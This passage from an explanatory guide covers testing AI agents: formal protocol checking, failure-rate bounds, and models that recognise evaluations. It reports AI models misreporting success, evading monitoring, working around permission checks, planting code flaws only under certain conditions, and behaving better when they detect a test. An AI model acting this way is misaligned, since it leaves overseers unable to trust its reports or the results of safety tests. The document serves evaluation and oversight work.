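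Anthropic has also tested its audits on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. The audits detected the problem in every exercise except the most recent, in which the model put flaws into code only under particular conditions. Anthropic's monitoring did detect that model's harmful behaviour, which is a good reason to keep monitoring an agent after it passes an audit.

A test of a possibly hostile model should use code to check the outcome wherever it can. AgentDojo does this, but many audits use one language model to grade another, and the grader may be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad conduct more leniently when told that a Claude model was responsible, though only by 0.1 points out of ten. Lynch and colleagues found that a model with a stake in the result may give false labels far more often.

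### Conformance testing with AgentRFC

Some questions about a design can be tested without a language model. Conformance testing checks whether software obeys its specification. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) extends it with a five-step method for checking whether the specifications of agent protocols are themselves secure.

1. **Collect the rules.** They extract every clause that affects behaviour or trust and note whether it is a requirement, a recommendation or an option. For MCP they found 37 clauses in eight documents.
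2. **Describe the protocol formally.** They translate the clauses into TLA+, a language that represents a system as a set of states and the steps between them. Each step belongs to the protocol, to the environment (such as a credential expiring) or to an attacker.
3. **State the security properties.** They write 11 principles as invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach.
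4. **Search for a counterexample.** A program called a model checker explores every reachable state of a small version of the system. When an invariant fails, the checker lists the steps that led there.
5. **Replay the steps.** An adapter turns them into calls to real protocol software, to see whether that software fails in the same way.

One invariant says that an agent may delegate only what it was originally allowed to do:

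delegated(*A*, *B*) ⊆ original permissions(*A*)

If the support agent may refund up to $50 but the protocol lets it pass on permission to refund $1,000, the checker will find a state that breaks this rule.

A company could check its own boundary in the same way. If the invariant is that refunds never total more than $500 in a day, the checker would try every order of events, including the one in which the boundary checks two simultaneous refunds before adding either to the day's total. If both pass and together break the limit, an engineer can turn this counterexample into a test by sending two such refunds to the real boundary at once.

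This approach suits a designer who distrusts the model because the checker tries every move that the formal description permits, so nobody has to guess what a hostile model would do. The description has to include the right moves, though. Zheng and Zhang's attacker is an outsider who controls the network, plants instructions, forges lists of an agent's abilities or passes on excessive authority. To cover a scheming model, engineers would add a step that lets the model send any well-formed call at any time.

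The checker found 33 violations across five protocols. Besides MCP and A2A, Zheng and Zhang examined the Agent Negotiation Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. Many of the violations are omissions in a specification, so software can have the weakness and still conform. A2A, for instance, sets no limit on what an agent may delegate. Others are breaches of a specification's own requirements. MCP required servers to sanitise tool outputs, but its reference software did not. None of the protocols required a comprehensive audit trail.

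Combining protocols created further problems. Zheng and Zhang modelled five combinations and checked 21 invariants, and 20 failed. In one case, an action that needs consent under one protocol could pass through another protocol that has no consent step. When one tool server forwarded calls to a second, all five invariants checked for that case failed. Checking each protocol alone would have revealed none of these problems, so a company that connects its MCP refund server to A2A agents has to test the connection as well.

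These findings are stronger for the written specifications than for real software. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on the reference software for two protocols and on official servers. Their introduction presents the violations as confirmed, while their discussion describes this testing as ongoing and leaves the individual results for a later version, after developers have had time to respond. The formal results also have limits:

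- The checker explored systems with only two or three agents and two capabilities. A counterexample at that size is genuine, but finding none would not prove a larger system safe.
- People interpreted the documents, so some violations may come from a misreading.
- An invariant can be too weak. The one for audit trails requires at least as many log entries as messages, and a log full of false entries would satisfy it.
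- Protocols change. One principle requires servers to revoke credentials when a session closes, but MCP no longer has sessions.

### What zero failures can show

When a language model does take part in a test, the result is a rate, and a small number of trials says little about rare failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

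(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the true rate were any higher, a test would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this allows in a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 629, the number of attacks in AgentDojo | 0.48% | 4,800 |
| 830 | 0.36% | 3,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

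A company that issues 1,000 refunds a day could pass 830 trials without a failure and still have three or four wrongful refunds every day.

**Repeated tasks** weaken the bound, because the trials are no longer independent. In one test of Claude Code, Anthropic ran 122 prompts ten times each, for 1,220 trials. If a model handles a prompt safely once, it will probably do so again, so the other nine runs add less information than nine new prompts would. A standard correction for this is

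effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With no correlation, 1,220 trials without a failure would give a bound of 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 222 trials and the bound rises to 1.4%. If every run of a prompt always went the same way, they would be worth only 122 trials, for a bound of about 2.5%. Related prompts cause the same problem, which is why Millstone and colleagues grouped their 71 tasks into 35 clusters when they tested Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement.

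**The unit of counting** can also make a rate look small. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which are single responses from the model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counted sessions instead. It found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and severe misreporting of success in about 2%, including false claims that a review agent had approved the work. A session can contain hundreds of completions. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of such an event, about 2% of 200-completion sessions would include at least one (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). This shows only that the two results could be compatible, because they cover different models and use different definitions.

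A search can cover many transcripts but include few in which the model had a chance to misbehave. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents. That is roughly one in 120 million, but this rate is almost useless as a measure of risk because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to enter someone else's system. A first scan for signs of internet access had narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination. In the British test with open internet access, by contrast, Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

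All these calculations assume that *p* stays the same after the test, but a model that chooses when to misbehave has no fixed *p*. It might make no wrongful refund in 830 trials, then make one when a refund is large and nobody seems to be watching. More trials give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test, but they can't show how it would behave when it can tell it isn't being tested.

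### Models that recognise tests

Current models can already tell an evaluation from real use. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

Developers now check a model's internal activity, as well as its written output, for signs that it thinks it is being tested. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language to examine transcripts flagged by its monitoring. In some, the model's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this down, and it behaved well. In others, it treated its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected them because they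 were worrying, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

Figures from its later audits suggest that the problem is growing. An investigator model with access to such tools reviews each transcript, and a second model scores how strongly awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The blogger cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), compares the share of transcripts with a score of at least 6 out of 10:

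| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, these numbers do not measure whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's other scores.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.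 It still shows why an operator should not assume that a new model will respond to being tested as its predecessor did.

The effect on the statistics is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the bound becomes

*p* ≤ 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *r*))

If the model recognises 90% of 830 trials as tests, only the other 83 count, and the bound rises from 0.36% to 3.6%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound.

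A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem note that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it detects no real consequences. This makes the simulated sabotage in Lynch and colleagues' experiments harder to interpret, since some of the models had written that they might be in a test.

Anthropic uses two main remedies for test awareness. It studies real use within the company, where there is no test to recognise, although ordinary work seldom includes the extreme situations in which a model might act badly. It also suppresses the internal activity associated with test awareness and runs the audit again. In Mythos Preview, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, especially cooperation with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In its April update, Anthropic judged the remaining risk to its conclusions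 to be low, but conceded it had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. In its August risk report, it listed as a limitation that test awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### What code can settle and what needs measuring

An engineer can test the refund server's limit by reading the code and sending a call for a $5,000 refund by hand. This test doesn't involve a model, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have recognised it as a test. Training a model to obey the limit doesn't give the same certainty because, as Christodorescu and colleagues stress, the chance that a model obeys a rule depends on the inputs and the context. That chance can change with a new model, a new kind of ticket or a longer session.

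| Question about the refund agent | How to answer it | Repeat when the model changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Can one refund exceed $50 without approval? | Inspect the server's code and send it larger calls | No |
| Can a day's refunds exceed $500? | Check the counter formally, including simultaneous calls | No |
| Can an approval release a different call? | Alter a stored call and confirm that the server refuses it | No |
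| Can the agent's code get out of the sandbox? | Check the settings, then attack the sandbox | Yes, because a more capable model may find new flaws |
| How much could the refund amounts leak? | Calculate the maximum from the permitted values | No, although the amount actually leaked may change |
| Does the agent follow instructions in tickets? | Plant some, and adapt them after each failure | Yes |
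| Does it refund the right customers? | Have people review a random sample of real refunds | Yes |
| Do staff notice a bad call? | Insert harmless test calls among the real ones | Yes, and whenever their workload changes |

The answers marked "no" depend on the conditions set out for the policy boundary, above all that every payment passes through it and that the model cannot change the rules. These conditions are facts about code and configuration, so the company can check them, and should check them again after any change to the system.

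A good result on a measured property applies to one model, with one set of instructions and tools, on the kinds of task tested. It is useful for choosing between models and finding common mistakes, but it is poor grounds for removing a limit, because the model may behave differently without it.

A designer can sometimes take a property that would have to be measured in the model and enforce it in code instead. If the model chooses the refund amount, the company has to measure how often it chooses wrongly, and repeat the measurement for each new model. The server could take the amount from the order record instead, and the company would then only have to test whether the server reads the record correctly.
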